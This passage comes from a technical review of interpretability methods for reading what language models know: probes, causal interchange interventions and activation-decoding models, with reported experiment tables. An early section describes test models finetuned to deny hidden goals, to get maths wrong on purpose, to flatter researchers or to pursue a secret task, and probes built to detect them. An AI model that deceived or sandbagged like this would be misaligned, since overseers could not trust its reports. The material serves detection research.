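More expressive probes might gain accuracy on familiar data by learning patterns that don't hold elsewhere. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) gives some evidence of this from a different task, detecting high-stakes conversations. On familiar data, a probe that learns which words to attend to scored 0.996, and a linear probe on average activations scored 0.993. On new data, the linear probe did better, scoring 0.774 against 0.755. Both differences are small compared with the drop of more than 0.2 in every probe's score from familiar to new data.

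The quirky-model experiments compared only linear probes. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to comparing simple and capable reporters on one elicitation task. It trained probes on 163,016 transcripts, nearly all of which contradict or agree with something stated earlier or widely known. It then tested the probes on eight finetuned versions of Qwen3.6-27B that deny having a hidden goal. Seven of these models came from Cooney and colleagues, and the eighth promotes a fictional cloud provider called Bird Labs.

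Their linear probe and their probe with a hidden layer read the same activations. A third probe, a small transformer, reads six layers over all of the last exchange. They also used an Activation Oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The final column compares the probabilities the model gives to "No" and "Yes" when asked whether it responded truthfully, without using a reporter.

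| Hidden behaviour | Linear | Hidden layer | Small transformer | Activation Oracle | Model's own answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assumes the user is a woman | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| Assumes the user is a man | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Flatters Anthropic researchers | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Gets maths wrong on purpose | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
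| Promotes Bird Labs | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Median of all eight | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.91 |

Extra capacity made little difference in the typical case, and asking the model worked as well as probing it. The Activation Oracle clearly beat the small transformer on only three of the eight models, and on those three the model's own answer also beat that probe. This may be because the oracle, which runs on the same base model, judges the denial much as the model would when asked. But Hollinsworth and colleagues warn that the comparison is uneven, because the oracle saw all 64 layers at every position while the probes saw far less. The oracle's advantage could come from greater access, more inference, or both.

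In other tests, the larger probes transferred better. At detecting an agent secretly pursuing a second task, all four probes scored within 0.05 of each other on most larger models. On Kimi K3, the largest, the linear probe scored 0.89, the hidden-layer probe 0.94 and the small transformer 0.98. The small transformer also reads more text than the linear probe, so this isn't purely an effect of capacity. On the two models with the fewest active parameters, the small transformer wrongly flagged at least 20% of honest answers about whether the model had relied on a hint. Capacity doesn't seem to harm transfer if the training data is large and varied, but a probe that raises few false alarms on one model may raise many on another.

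The strongest evidence that these probes read something in the model comes from two models that deny having a particular goal in identical words. The denial is a lie for one model and true for the other. The small transformer separated them with an AUROC of 0.995, which a reporter that saw only the text could not have done.

The maths result is harder to interpret. The small transformer's score rose from 0.63 to 0.93 when the conversation already contained an example of the model getting a maths question wrong. Hollinsworth and colleagues take this as a sign that the model didn't believe it had the goal until it saw the example. But the example also adds a wrong answer to the conversation, and the probe had trained on statements that contradict their context, so it may be detecting a contradiction that a careful reader could also find.

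## Causal tests passed by randomly initialised networks

Accuracy alone can't show whether a probe reads something the model uses. The general truth direction in Llama-3.3-70B, for example, predicted correct answers well but had little influence on the model's answers. Researchers can change activations to test whether the reporter's answer depends on the activations it receives and, separately, whether the predictor's own behaviour depends on the property the reporter names.

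Whether a reporter uses the predictor's activations doesn't show whether the predictor uses the information reported. In the van example, a reporter that assumes vans travel at 60 km/h ignores the activations, although the predictor's forecast depends heavily on the van's position. A reporter that factors the plate number does depend on the activations, but the factors don't affect the forecast.

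### Swapping or blanking the reporter's input

To test whether a reporter uses the predictor's activations, a researcher can run the predictor on two vans, one it forecasts will be at 15 km and one it forecasts will be at 20 km. The reporter gets the same question twice, once with each set of activations. If its answer moves from 15 to 20, it depends on the activations. If it answers 30 both times, the answer did not come from the activations.

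Blanking replaces the activations with zeros, or with their average over many inputs. Any answers the reporter still gets right must come from the question and its own general knowledge. Zeros can be misleading, since a reporter that wasn't trained on them may answer wrongly just because they are unfamiliar. A swap avoids this by using only real activations.

Passing the swap test is fairly weak evidence of honest reporting, because ARC's human simulator and the reporter with a random seed would both pass. The factoring reporter would pass too, since its answer changes from 53 and 61 to 53 and 59 when the swap changes the plate number from 3233 to 3127. The test can catch a reporter that answers from its own knowledge, but not one that infers its answer from what it has read.

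### Removing or changing a property

Testing the predictor means changing its activations and letting it finish its computation. In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues removed properties such as part of speech from BERT's activations and measured how its word predictions changed. They found that high probing accuracy for a property does not mean the model uses it for its main task.

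One way to remove a property from a model's activations is to train a linear probe for it and subtract the part of each activation along the probe's direction. If that direction is the first coordinate axis, (3, 4) becomes (0, 4). Another probe may still find the property along a different direction, so the researcher repeats this until no linear probe does better than guessing. Removing many directions can damage the model in unrelated ways, so a fair test compares the result with removing the same number of random directions. The model may also still use the property in a nonlinear form, which this procedure does not remove.

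This test is close to ARC's standard for knowledge, but it can be too strict for ELK. Removing latitude shouldn't change the quirky models' answers about hemispheres on Bob's prompts, although probes could recover the correct answers from the same prompts. If people want to know what a model knows but doesn't say, they can't dismiss a property just because the model's current output doesn't depend on it.

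Another test adds a direction to the model's activations. In *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), Marks and Tegmark find truth directions with mass-mean probing, which subtracts the average activations of false statements from those of true ones. If the model uses this direction, adding it to the activations of a false statement should make the model treat the statement as true. They took their probing and causal results as evidence that sufficiently large models compute the truth of statements and represent it linearly.

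Pushing a predictor's activations along a direction can change its output as expected even if the reporter mislabels the direction. Suppose all vans leave at 14:00 and a probe predicts which ones will reach the border after 16:45. The probe will probably find the direction for speed. Pushing a van towards "late" might lower its speed from 30 to 24 km/h, which would reduce the forecast distance at 14:30 from 15 to 12 km, even though the predictor represents nothing about the border. A stricter test has to check how the labelled property combines with the rest of the input.

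### Transplanting part of an activation

Interchange interventions do this by comparing the network with a hypothesised algorithm. For example, the text "Juana and Kristi found a mango, and Kristi gave it to" should continue with "Juana". A simple algorithm for this task computes one intermediate variable, which is whether the giver was introduced first or second. If the giver was introduced first, the algorithm outputs the second name. Otherwise, it outputs the first.

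Now take another text, "Omar and Lena found a book, and Omar gave it to", where the giver came first. If we transplant only this variable into the mango text, the algorithm outputs "Kristi". Neither text would normally produce that answer, so it is a demanding prediction about the network. The test then goes as follows:

1. Run the network on both texts up to some layer.
2. Use a reversible function, called an alignment map, to turn each text's activations into an equal number of new coordinates. Some of these coordinates are supposed to hold the variable.
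3. Replace those coordinates for the mango text with the ones for the book text.
4. Turn the result back into activations and let the network finish.
5. Check whether it outputs "Kristi".

Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such pairs on which the network agrees with the algorithm. If it is high, researchers say the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network or, more informally, that the network implements the algorithm.

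Researchers don't usually know where a network stores a variable, so they train the map. Distributed alignment search, a method from Geiger and colleagues, adjusts the map by gradient descent until the network's outputs after each swap match the algorithm's. Its maps can only rotate the activations, which assumes that the network stores the variable linearly. The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require linear storage, and a nonlinear map could find variables that a rotation would miss.

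### Why an unrestricted map always passes

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if the map can be any reversible function, any algorithm that solves a task is a causal abstraction of any network that solves it. Their theorem relies on five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as texts and digital images can.
- Different inputs have different activations at every layer.
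- At every layer, there are activations that would lead the network to each possible output.
- The network is large enough to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one spare unit per layer.
- The network already solves the task.

The proof builds a map that performs nearly all of the computation. Suppose the mango text is number 17 on the list of inputs and the book text is number 42. The map turns their activations into (17, 17) and (42, 42), and the first coordinate is supposed to hold the variable. The swap then produces (42, 17). No text has these coordinates, so the map can turn them back into any activations not already assigned to other coordinates. The giver comes first in text 42, and the second name in text 17 is Kristi, so we choose activations that make the network output "Kristi". We do the same for every other pair of texts. Without a swap, (17, 17)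 turns back into the original activations and the network behaves as usual.

Every swap now succeeds, but the algorithm's steps take place in the map. The network contributes only a different set of activations for each text and a way of producing each output.

This is reporter-side inference, and it is harder to notice here than in a probe. A probe that works out the answer itself only outputs it, and a control task can sometimes expose this. The map writes its result back into the network, so the network's own output seems to confirm that the network had the variable. Sutter and colleagues compare this to the earlier debate over large and small probes, which they say researchers never resolved. The theorem shows that interventions, which were meant to avoid that problem by testing what the network actually uses, do so only if we also limit what the map may compute.

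The assumptions are fairly mild for language models. Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers with random weights almost surely give different inputs different activations, if we ignore rounding. Some language models can't produce every word in their vocabulary, which would violate the third assumption, but this seems rare in practice. The theorem doesn't cover networks that fail the task, because the network has to match the algorithm without a swap. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that gradient descent will find the map or that the map will work on new inputs.

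### Scores on trained and untrained networks

Sutter and colleagues tested how far this happens with three kinds of trainable map: an identity map, which swaps individual units; a linear map, which rotates the activations; and a nonlinear map, which is a small reversible neural network.

One task gives a network four short lists of numbers and asks whether the first pair and the second pair either both match or both differ. A network with three layers of 16 units learned this almost perfectly. With linear maps, the score for an algorithm that checks each pair separately fell sharply in the third layer, which suggested that the results of those checks were easier to find in earlier layers. With nonlinear maps, the score was close to perfect at every layer, so the difference between layers disappeared. The most powerful map still scored over 80% on a network with random weights.

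The nonlinear maps failed on one algorithm, which copies the first list and then computes the answer in a single step. All three kinds of map scored about 50% on it. Sutter and colleagues think their nonlinear map was too small. Trained on only 1,000 examples, it scored over 99% on them, but with 1.28 million it never got above 55%, even on its training data. The limit on the map's size therefore prevented a false positive, but only because the task happened to be too hard for that map.

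Another task tests whether the method can tell two algorithms apart. The network must decide whether the statement "(A and B) or (B and C)" is true, where each letter stands for a match between two lists. One algorithm, And-Or-And, computes the two "ands" and then combines them. The other, And-Or, checks whether A or C holds and whether B does. Both always give the same answer, so only an intervention can distinguish them. Sutter and colleagues trained networks to follow one or the other and then ran the test on the second layer.

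| Network trained to follow | Map | Score for And-Or-And | Score for And-Or |
|---|---|---|---|
| And-Or-And | Linear | about 100% | about 75% |
| And-Or-And | Nonlinear | about 100% | nearly 100% |
| And-Or | Linear | about 65% | about 100% |
| And-Or | Nonlinear | about 100% | about 100% |

With linear maps, the test identifies the right algorithm in both cases, though the wrong one still gets a fairly high score. With nonlinear maps, the test can't distinguish the two algorithms. This evidence is especially useful because we know which algorithm each network learned.

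Sutter and colleagues also tested four Pythia language models, with between 31 and 410 million parameters, on predicting who receives the mango. Only the two larger models learned the task. With random weights, all four models reached 100% alignment with the algorithm under a nonlinear map. The two small models also aligned with it after training, though less well, despite being unable to do the task. The researchers suspect that the small models' activations had become harder for the map to use late in training.

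They also followed the 410-million-parameter model through training. It began to learn the task at about step 3,000, but an eight-layer nonlinear map scored nearly 100% at every step, starting from the random weights. Maps with one or two layers reached 100% only later in training. The linear map's score rose roughly with the model's accuracy and came close to 100% only at the end.

This makes the linear map look like the better tool. Sutter and colleagues say they are inclined to agree, but they can't justify the preference formally. The linear map sometimes scored higher than the model did on the task, so it may also have learned part of the task. In earlier experiments by other researchers, rotations sometimes scored above chance on random networks too.

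### Tests on new names

A map that has learned facts about particular inputs should fail on unfamiliar ones. In the main experiments, the training and test data shared names but no sentences. When Sutter and colleagues tested on names that were not in the training data, even a nonlinear map no longer worked on the random version of the 410-million-parameter model. On the trained version, the nonlinear map still scored 100%, and the linear map did reasonably well.

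This is a strong reply to the most alarming result. A random network gives each name its own activations, so a map can learn how to handle the names it was trained on but not new ones. The trained network probably represents who is giving in a way that doesn't depend on the name, so a map could use that representation for any sentence.

Sutter and colleagues conclude that generalisation should play a central role in causal tests. But testing for generalisation doesn't rule out inference by the map. Like the small probe for subject-verb agreement, a map might learn a general rule for combining facts that the network stores separately, and it would then pass the test on new names.

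For ELK, the new inputs would also have to include cases that people can't check. Suppose a researcher wants to transplant "the robber took the diamond" from one plan into another. To train the map, the researcher has to know what footage should follow. People can work this out for simple thefts, but then they have to trust the map on complicated ones, just as they had to trust the reporter.

### Limits on the map

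The other reply is to restrict the map in advance. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), Geiger, Harding and Icard argue that whether a network implements an algorithm depends on which operations on the network we accept as evidence. They report no known case in which a pretrained large language model stores a causal variable nonlinearly. If this holds up, linear maps would miss very little.

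Sutter and colleagues cite several studies as strong evidence for nonlinear storage. Their apparent disagreement with Geiger, Harding and Icard is partly about what counts as linear. Geiger, Harding and Icard count the circle of weekdays as a linear feature with more than one dimension, because it lies in a flat plane that a linear map can isolate, while others treat it as evidence against linearity. Both sides accept that some small recurrent networks have nonlinear representations, so it would be risky to assume that a future predictor won't.

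Linear maps can also create false positives. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows that an intervention can make a model behave as if a feature had changed by activating a dormant pathway. Suppose part of an activation is two numbers, r and s. The network ignores r, which is −1 for some inputs and 1 for others. On ordinary inputs s is always 0, but the network's output would change if s became positive.

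We can also swap only the part of the activation that lies along the diagonal between r and s. Going from an input with (−1, 0) to one with (1, 0) adds (2, 0), and the part of this difference along the diagonal is (1, 1), so the swap moves the activation from (−1, 0) to (0, 1). The output changes because the swap read r and wrote to s, which the network never does on its own, but the result looks as if the network used r.

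Makelov and colleagues conclude that researchers who use such interventions need further evidence that the network uses the part they changed, not that they should give up on the interventions. Wu and colleagues replied in 2024 that using a direction the network ignores isn't necessarily a mistake, because a real feature may partly overlap with such a direction.

Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, extend the problem to directions that the network does use, but for another purpose. They invented an absurd grammar rule, that a male subject takes a singular verb and a female subject a plural one ("the woman are"). No competent model follows this rule, but models do have activations that separate male from female subjects, and others that control whether the next verb is singular or plural.

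Suppose r now stands for gender, with −1 for male and 1 for female, and n controls the verb, which is plural if n is above 0. All the subjects are singular, with n at −1.5. Swapping along any single direction after a rotation can raise n by at most 1, to −0.5, so the verb stays singular. A more general linear map can define a coordinate that depends only on r but adds one unit to n for each unit of change in r. Replacing a man's value with a woman's raises this coordinate by 2, so n goes to 0.5 and the verb becomes plural, even though r and n are unrelated in the network.

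A similar result occurred in a real model with a billion parameters. Sutter and colleagues used a map that rotates the activations, then applies a free linear transformation to just two coordinates. Transplanting gender with this map strongly changed the odds of a plural verb at many layers, while rotations alone had a weaker and less consistent effect. They also prove that such maps exist whenever the directions are separated clearly enough, and that a rotation is enough under stricter conditions.

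The same problem can affect a more plausible hypothesis than that rule of grammar. Llama 3.1 8B adds two-digit numbers with over 99% accuracy, and researchers had suggested that it might keep a variable for carrying the one. Rotations hadn't revealed this variable, but the slightly more powerful map did. For example, transplanting "no carry" from 18 + 11 into 27 + 64 should change the answer from 91 to 81, and swaps of this kind often worked.

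Sutter and colleagues then found that, within the two coordinates, one direction separated sums that carry from sums that don't, while a perpendicular direction changed the answer by ten. For ordinary subject-verb agreement, by contrast, the direction that separated the sentences also controlled the verb. When they removed both coordinates from the model, its accuracy on addition fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, compared with an average of 99.12% when they removed random pairs, so the model barely needed the two coordinates.

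They caution that language models can compensate for missing parts, so a small drop is less conclusive than it seems. The model may also have a real variable for carrying that it stores nonlinearly, and looking for it would require a more powerful map.

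## Language models describing activations in the PersonaQA tests

Probes and alignment maps start with no knowledge, so they can add only what they learn from their training examples. A language model already has extensive knowledge of cities, companies and people. It would also be a far more useful reporter than a probe, because people can ask it any question they can put into words, while a probe only chooses between the labels it was trained on. Several groups have therefore built decoder models, which are language models that receive another model's activations and describe them or answer questions about them.

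### Putting an activation into a prompt

The simplest decoders need no training. In *Patchscopes*, Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024) copy an activation from one run of a model into another. To see what an activation for "United States" contains, they run the model on a text that mentions the country and copy the activation at the word "States" from one layer. Then they run a second prompt, "The largest city in x", replace the activation at "x" with the copied one, and let the model continue. If it writes "New York City", the copied activation was enough to produce that answer. The second run can also use a different model, with a trained map that converts one model's activations into the other's.

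The second run can access the original text only through the activation. But Ghandeharioun and colleagues warn that the layers after the insertion can add information, so the activation might not contain the whole answer. It might identify only the United States, and the decoder might supply the city from its own knowledge.

The comparison with linear probes has the same ambiguity. On 12 tasks with GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, the decoder did significantly better than the probe on six and significantly worse on one. Given a company's name, the decoder named the chief executive 47.8% of the time, compared with 5.0% for the probe. A probe can only name executives who appeared in its training examples, which numbered fewer than 40 for half the tasks, whereas GPT-J may have known the executives already.

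Ghandeharioun and colleagues also had Vicuna, a 13-billion-parameter model, describe its own activations for "Diana, Princess of Wales" layer by layer. It described a country in the United Kingdom from the first two layers, a royal title from the fourth, and Diana herself, including her marriage and humanitarian work, from the sixth. This is fairly good evidence that the model combines the words of her name over those layers, but much weaker evidence that the sixth layer held anything about humanitarian work, because a decoder that recognised the name could add that from its own knowledge. The researchers scored such descriptions by their similarity to Wikipedia. The 13-billion-parameter Vicuna generally described the 7-billion-parameter model's activations better than the smaller model did, but this measure favours a decoder that knows more about famous people.

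In one experiment, the decoder clearly reached conclusions that the target had not. Vicuna could say which company created Visual Basic Script and who ran Microsoft, but it often failed when a single question combined the two steps. It answered 19.57% of 46 such questions correctly. When Ghandeharioun and colleagues moved its intermediate answer into the prompt for the second step, accuracy rose to 50%, counting a question as correct if any combination of layers worked. They present this as a way to correct reasoning errors, and it seems useful for that. But many of those correct answers would misreport what Vicuna had worked out on its own.

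Chen, Vondrick and Mao (2024), in *SelfIE*, developed a similar method at about the same time. They ask a model to summarise a message that consists only of the inserted activation. The model tends to keep writing after it has described the activation, so they score how much each word depends on it:

relevancy = P(word, with the activation) − P(word, without it)

Both probabilities also depend on the prompt and the words already written. Suppose the decoder writes "Mount Everest is a popular tourist attraction". "Everest" might have a probability of 0.90 with the activation and 0.01 without it, for a score of 0.89. The earlier words make "tourist" likely even without the activation, so its probabilities might be 0.40 and 0.38, for a score of only 0.02.

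This blanking test for single words would catch the remark about tourists, but not a decoder that recognises Microsoft in the activation and immediately writes the name of the company's chief executive from memory. Removing the activation would make that name much less likely, so the name would still score highly.

Chen and colleagues also tested SelfIE on text-based games, where the decoder had to choose between two possible states of an object. It was right 60% to 80% of the time, about as often as a linear probe trained on 100 examples.

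LatentQA, from Pan, Chen and Steinhardt, trains the decoder. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a commercial language model writes control prompts, each meant to give the target model an attribute such as a goal or a persona, and writes questions and answers about that attribute. The researchers record the target's activations on each prompt and finetune the decoder to answer the questions from those activations. For example, the decoder may have to say that the assistant will express itself creatively, with metaphors from art and design.

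The same model writes the prompts and the answers, so the decoder learns to give the answers a careful reader would expect from the prompt. It could get every training question right by recovering the prompt and using only that. ARC's human simulator would also get them right, for the same reason.

The method may also be hard to reproduce. *Doc2LoRA Provides Decodable Representations of Scientific Ideas* (2026) reports that LatentQA did not work from the released code and trained model. The study instead inserted activations without training, which preserved only weak information about the source document. However, the group whose work most of the rest of this section covers trained its own decoders with the same code and got results consistent with the original ones.

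### Two readers that never see an activation

In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) asked whether decoders report privileged information, meaning information that people can get only from the target's internals, and not from its input or from general knowledge. They used the same six fact-retrieval tasks as earlier studies, with Llama 3.1 8B as both target and decoder, and compared the decoders with two readers that receive only text.

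One reader is an ordinary copy of Llama that gets the target's input text and the question. The other uses text inversion, in which a separate model reconstructs the input text from the target's activations and Llama answers the question from the reconstruction. A response counts as correct if the right answer appears in its first 20 tokens (words or parts of words).

| Task | Questions | Original text | Reconstructed text | LatentQA decoder | Patchscopes |
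|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency of a country | 128 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.31 |
| Country a dish comes from | 36 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.45 | 0.21 |
| Athlete's position | 1,344 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.41 |
| Athlete's sport | 1,088 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.73 |
| Company behind a product | 864 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.32 |
| Constellation of a star | 176 | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Average | | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.38 |

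The decoder with access to the activations did no better on average than a model that read the original text. It was significantly better on the two athlete tasks, which have the most questions. If every question counts equally, the decoder scores about 0.71 and the text-reading model 0.66. But for Ministral, the other model in the study, the decoder scores 0.66 and the text-reading model 0.69 on the same basis. The scoring also favours LatentQA decoders, because they are trained to give short answers, while ordinary chat models often take more than 20 tokens to answer.

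These tasks therefore can't show whether a decoder reports a target's own conclusions. The target, the decoder and the text reader all started as the same model and know roughly the same facts, so they should give similar answers wherever the knowledge comes from.

When the inverter had the activations for every word, its reconstructions scored 95 out of 100 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with the original text. This supports the argument, made in the debate over probes, that activations contain the whole sentence. A decoder that receives all the activations could in principle work by reading the input from them.

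Patchscopes receives the activation for only one word, and reconstructing text from that single activation worked much worse, with a BLEU score of 13 at best. A text about a team "moving into Pizza Hut Park in 2005" became one about moving to the Emirates Stadium in 2005. Answers from these reconstructions still averaged about 0.31, compared with 0.38 for Patchscopes. Patchscopes had 32 attempts at each question because it could insert the activation into any of the decoder's layers, and it averaged about 0.10 when limited to one layer. Its scores are also unstable, as running the trials one after another instead of in parallel raised the average from 0.38 to 0.49.

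Text inversion shows that the text is enough to produce these scores, but not that decoders reconstruct the text internally. A decoder might get the same answers by using the activations in some other way.

The answers do depend on the activations. When Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues trained a Ministral decoder on Llama's activations, it scored between 0 and 0.20 on the six tasks. For a text about paella and the Balearic Islands, it gave Japan as the dish's country of origin. Ministral often does well on these tasks when it can read the text, so the low scores probably come from failing to recover the subject from Llama's activations rather than from missing facts. The researchers accept that better training might fix this.

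A suggestion in the question can also override the activations. The Llama decoder was given activations from a text about a New Zealand coin. When the question stated that the currency must be the shekel, the decoder agreed. When the question only suggested the forint, with some doubt, the decoder correctly answered the New Zealand dollar.

### Biographies that only the target has read

To separate the target's knowledge from the decoder's, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues finetuned targets on facts that no other model could have learned. Their dataset, PersonaQA, gives each of 72 invented people a country and a favourite food, drink, music genre, sport and board game. The finetuning data was 500 biographies and interviews per person, written by language models. The researchers then ran the target on "My name is" followed by a person's name, and asked a decoder that had not been trained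 on these texts for the person's country and favourites.

The dataset has three versions. In the plausible version, the attributes suit the name, so Mohammad Aziz comes from Pakistan and likes cricket. In the shuffled version, people swap attributes, so he might come from France and like skiing. In the fantasy version, the names and attributes are made up, such as Gravos Brixuna of Veloria, who plays zephyrball. The table gives Llama's accuracy, averaged over the six attributes.

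| Facts the target learned | Text alone | LatentQA decoder | Patchscopes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | 0.15 | 0.33 | 0.23 |
| Shuffled | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| Fantasy | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On the plausible version, the decoder seems to have got some information from the target. It named the right country 72% of the time, twice as often as the text reader. Ministral's decoder was right every time, while its text reader was right 3% of the time. The text reader was a weak control, though, because many of its failures came from refusing to answer or writing too much.

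The shuffled version was a better test. The Llama decoder's accuracy on countries fell to 3%, but its answers matched the original, unshuffled countries 94% of the time. It was guessing a likely country from the name, even though the target had learned a different one. The 94% was higher than the 72% it scored on a target that had learned the plausible countries as facts.

Patchscopes appeared to keep some ability on shuffled sports (0.24) and board games (0.27). So the researchers had an ordinary model guess 32 times without activations, the same number of attempts Patchscopes had. That model scored 0.19 on both, so Patchscopes' apparent success probably came mostly from repeated guessing among a few popular sports and games.

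On the fantasy version, every method scored zero. The target had learned these facts, since it correctly completed sentences such as "Gravos Brixuna is from" between 50% and 92% of the time, depending on the attribute. The facts therefore weren't strictly privileged, because anyone could have got them by prompting the target. But a decoder that can't report them is unlikely to be much use for finding facts that prompting doesn't reveal.

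Even so, the zero is hard to interpret. A model's weights can store facts that its activations don't contain at a given moment. The target has little need to retrieve Gravos Brixuna's favourite drink to continue "My name is Gravos Brixuna", and it may do so only when asked about it. In that case, the drink wasn't in the activations for the decoder to find. This also wouldn't clearly count as a failure by ARC's standard, because the drink doesn't help the target predict the next word.

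Another experiment avoids this problem because the target has to infer the answer. The target reads a description of a person's country and tastes that ends with "Their name is", so its activations should reflect its best guess at the name. The target had learned the shuffled facts, while the decoder had learned the plausible facts about the same people. Using activations from the last layers, the decoder gave at least part of the correct name in up to 14% of cases, but it never gave the full name.

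The decoder probably did read a little from the target's activations here. Its own knowledge would have led it to the wrong person, and Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues think the decoder picked up the first name that the target was about to write. Letting the target finish the sentence would have revealed as much.

### Teaching the decoder the facts

The researchers next tried teaching the decoder as well. They invented 200 more fantasy people, with at most ten possible answers for each attribute. The target learned about all of them, and the decoder learned about 160 before its LatentQA training. The test questions were about the other 40, whom only the target had learned about.

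They also reversed the situation by giving the taught decoder activations from an ordinary Llama that had never learned anything about these people. If the decoder reported only the target's knowledge, it should have scored zero. The averages over the six attributes were:

| Reporter | Only the target had learned about the people | Only the decoder had learned about them |
|---|---|---|
| LatentQA decoder | 0.24 | 0.27 |
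| Patchscopes | 0.35 | 0.37 |
| Linear probe | 0.25 | not tested |

The second column shows that these decoders can report facts the target doesn't have. They are like the van reporter that assumes a speed of 60 km/h, except that they also need the activations to identify the person in question. A reviewer who relied on such a decoder would believe that the target knew about Gravos Brixuna when it had never encountered him. The scoring makes this more likely, because a decoder gets no credit for answering that the target doesn't know.

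Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues conclude from the first column that a decoder may need training on the same data as its target. Accuracy did rise from zero, but this is weak evidence that the decoder reads the target's activations. With ten options, a decoder that has learned only the list of possible answers would get at least 10% right by guessing, and more if some answers are common. Patchscopes gets 32 guesses. The probe results don't resolve this, because the probe may also have learned which answers are most common. The target could recall only 20% of the countries, so the country results are very weak evidence.

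The main models all had about eight billion parameters, which limits what the experiments show about other decoders. The researchers leave open whether larger decoders would be more faithful. Larger decoders could be more or less faithful, since a larger model may read activations better but also has more knowledge of its own to substitute.

The LatentQA training data also did little to teach the decoders the skill that PersonaQA tests. The training answers follow from a prompt, so a decoder can succeed without reporting any fact that only the target knows. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes earlier decoders as narrowly trained and evaluated, and trains its own on more varied data. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues suggest testing on inputs that the target and decoder would answer differently, and checking whether the target's activations change the decoder's answer. Training on such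 inputs might also help, because a decoder that guessed from the name would then make mistakes.

### A model explaining itself

In PersonaQA, similarity between target and decoder mostly causes confusion, because the decoder's own answers are easy to mistake for the target's. But Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) see similarity as an advantage in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*. They tested whether a model trained to explain its own computations does so more accurately than other models trained to explain the same computations.

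The correct answers come from experiments on the target, not from a model that reads the target's prompt. In the first task, an explainer receives a direction in the target's activations and describes which texts activate it. For example, if a direction is active on "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris", a good description is "city names". The training directions come from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits activations into a large number of more specific features.

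The target model was Llama 3.1 8B. The table gives two kinds of scores, both out of 100. For features that were not in the training data, another model judged each description against an existing one. For ordinary activations, the score measures how well the description predicts which words activate the direction.

| Explainer | New features | Ordinary activations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (same model as the target) | 76.2 | 49.7 |
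| Llama 3 8B | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, pretrained conversion | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, untrained conversion | 63.9 | 12.6 |
| Qwen3 8B | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Description of the most similar training feature | 58.5 | 38.9 |
| SelfIE, without training | 40.1 | 43.3 |

Explainers whose activations differ in size from the target's need a linear map to convert them. Li, Guo and colleagues trained this map together with the explainer, but in one version they first trained it to match the two models' activations. This raised the 70-billion-parameter model's score on ordinary activations from 12.6 to 33.8, so a large part of its difficulty came from the target's internal format. The older Llama 3 8B did as well as the target itself, which suggests that an explainer mainly needs activations similar to its own. Self-explanation also needed less data. With 0.8% of the training features, Llama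 reached at least 71% of its final score on every measure, while Qwen reached between 24% and 66%.

In the other two tasks, the explainer predicts the result of an experiment on the target, which is now Qwen3 8B. The first experiment replaces some of Qwen's activations for "Paris is the capital of" with those for "Rome is the capital of", and the explainer predicts whether the answer changes and to what. Qwen's predictions were exactly right 64.0% of the time and Llama's 54.1%. The second adds a hint such as "Hint: B" to a multiple-choice question, and the explainer predicts how the answer would change without it. Qwen was right 83.4% of the time and Llama 58.1%. Without training, Qwen scored only 5.0% and 8.9% on the two tasks, so simply asking a model to explain itself is not reliable.

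This is better evidence of access to the target than the fact-retrieval scores, because the correct answers depend on what the target does. But an explainer that starts as a copy of the target can also answer the hint question by working out how it would answer without the hint. Its answer will usually match the target's because they began with the same weights. The explainer is then doing its own inference, but it follows the predictor's reasoning, like ARC's honest reporter that recomputed the first 40 steps. This method would probably be less reliable if later finetuning had changed the target, as in PersonaQA, unless the explainer started from the changed version.

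People can get the training labels by experimenting on the target, which is an important practical advantage because they don't need to know the answers to hard questions, such as those about ARC's difficult thefts. But the labels cover only what activates a feature or changes an output, so an explainer could get all of them right without having learned to report whether the diamond is still in the room.

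## Activation Oracles and answers recovered from nearby text

In *Activation Oracles*, published in December 2025, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues trained decoder models meant to answer almost any question about activations, including questions unlike those in their training. They tested the decoders on models with hidden knowledge.

### Training on a million examples

An Activation Oracle starts as a copy of the target model, which the researchers then finetune. Its prompt contains the number of the layer that the activations came from, a row of question marks as placeholders, and a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" Early in the oracle's computation, after its second layer, the researchers add one of the target's activations at each placeholder:

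new activation = h + |h| × (v ÷ |v|)

In this formula, h is the oracle's own activation at the placeholder, v is the target's activation, and the bars mean length. If h is (3, 4), which has length 5, and v is (0, 20), the result is (3, 4) + 5 × (0, 1) = (3, 9). If v were (0, 200), the result would be the same, so the oracle receives the direction of the target's activation but not its length. LatentQA replaces the decoder's activation instead of adding to it. When Karvonen and colleagues tried replacement at the same layer, activations grew about 100,000-fold during training.

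| Training task | Examples | Typical question |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting nearby text | 600,000 | Which words came just before this? |
| Yes-or-no classification | 336,000 | Is this statement true? |
| Questions about the assistant's instructions | 64,000 | What is the assistant's tone? |

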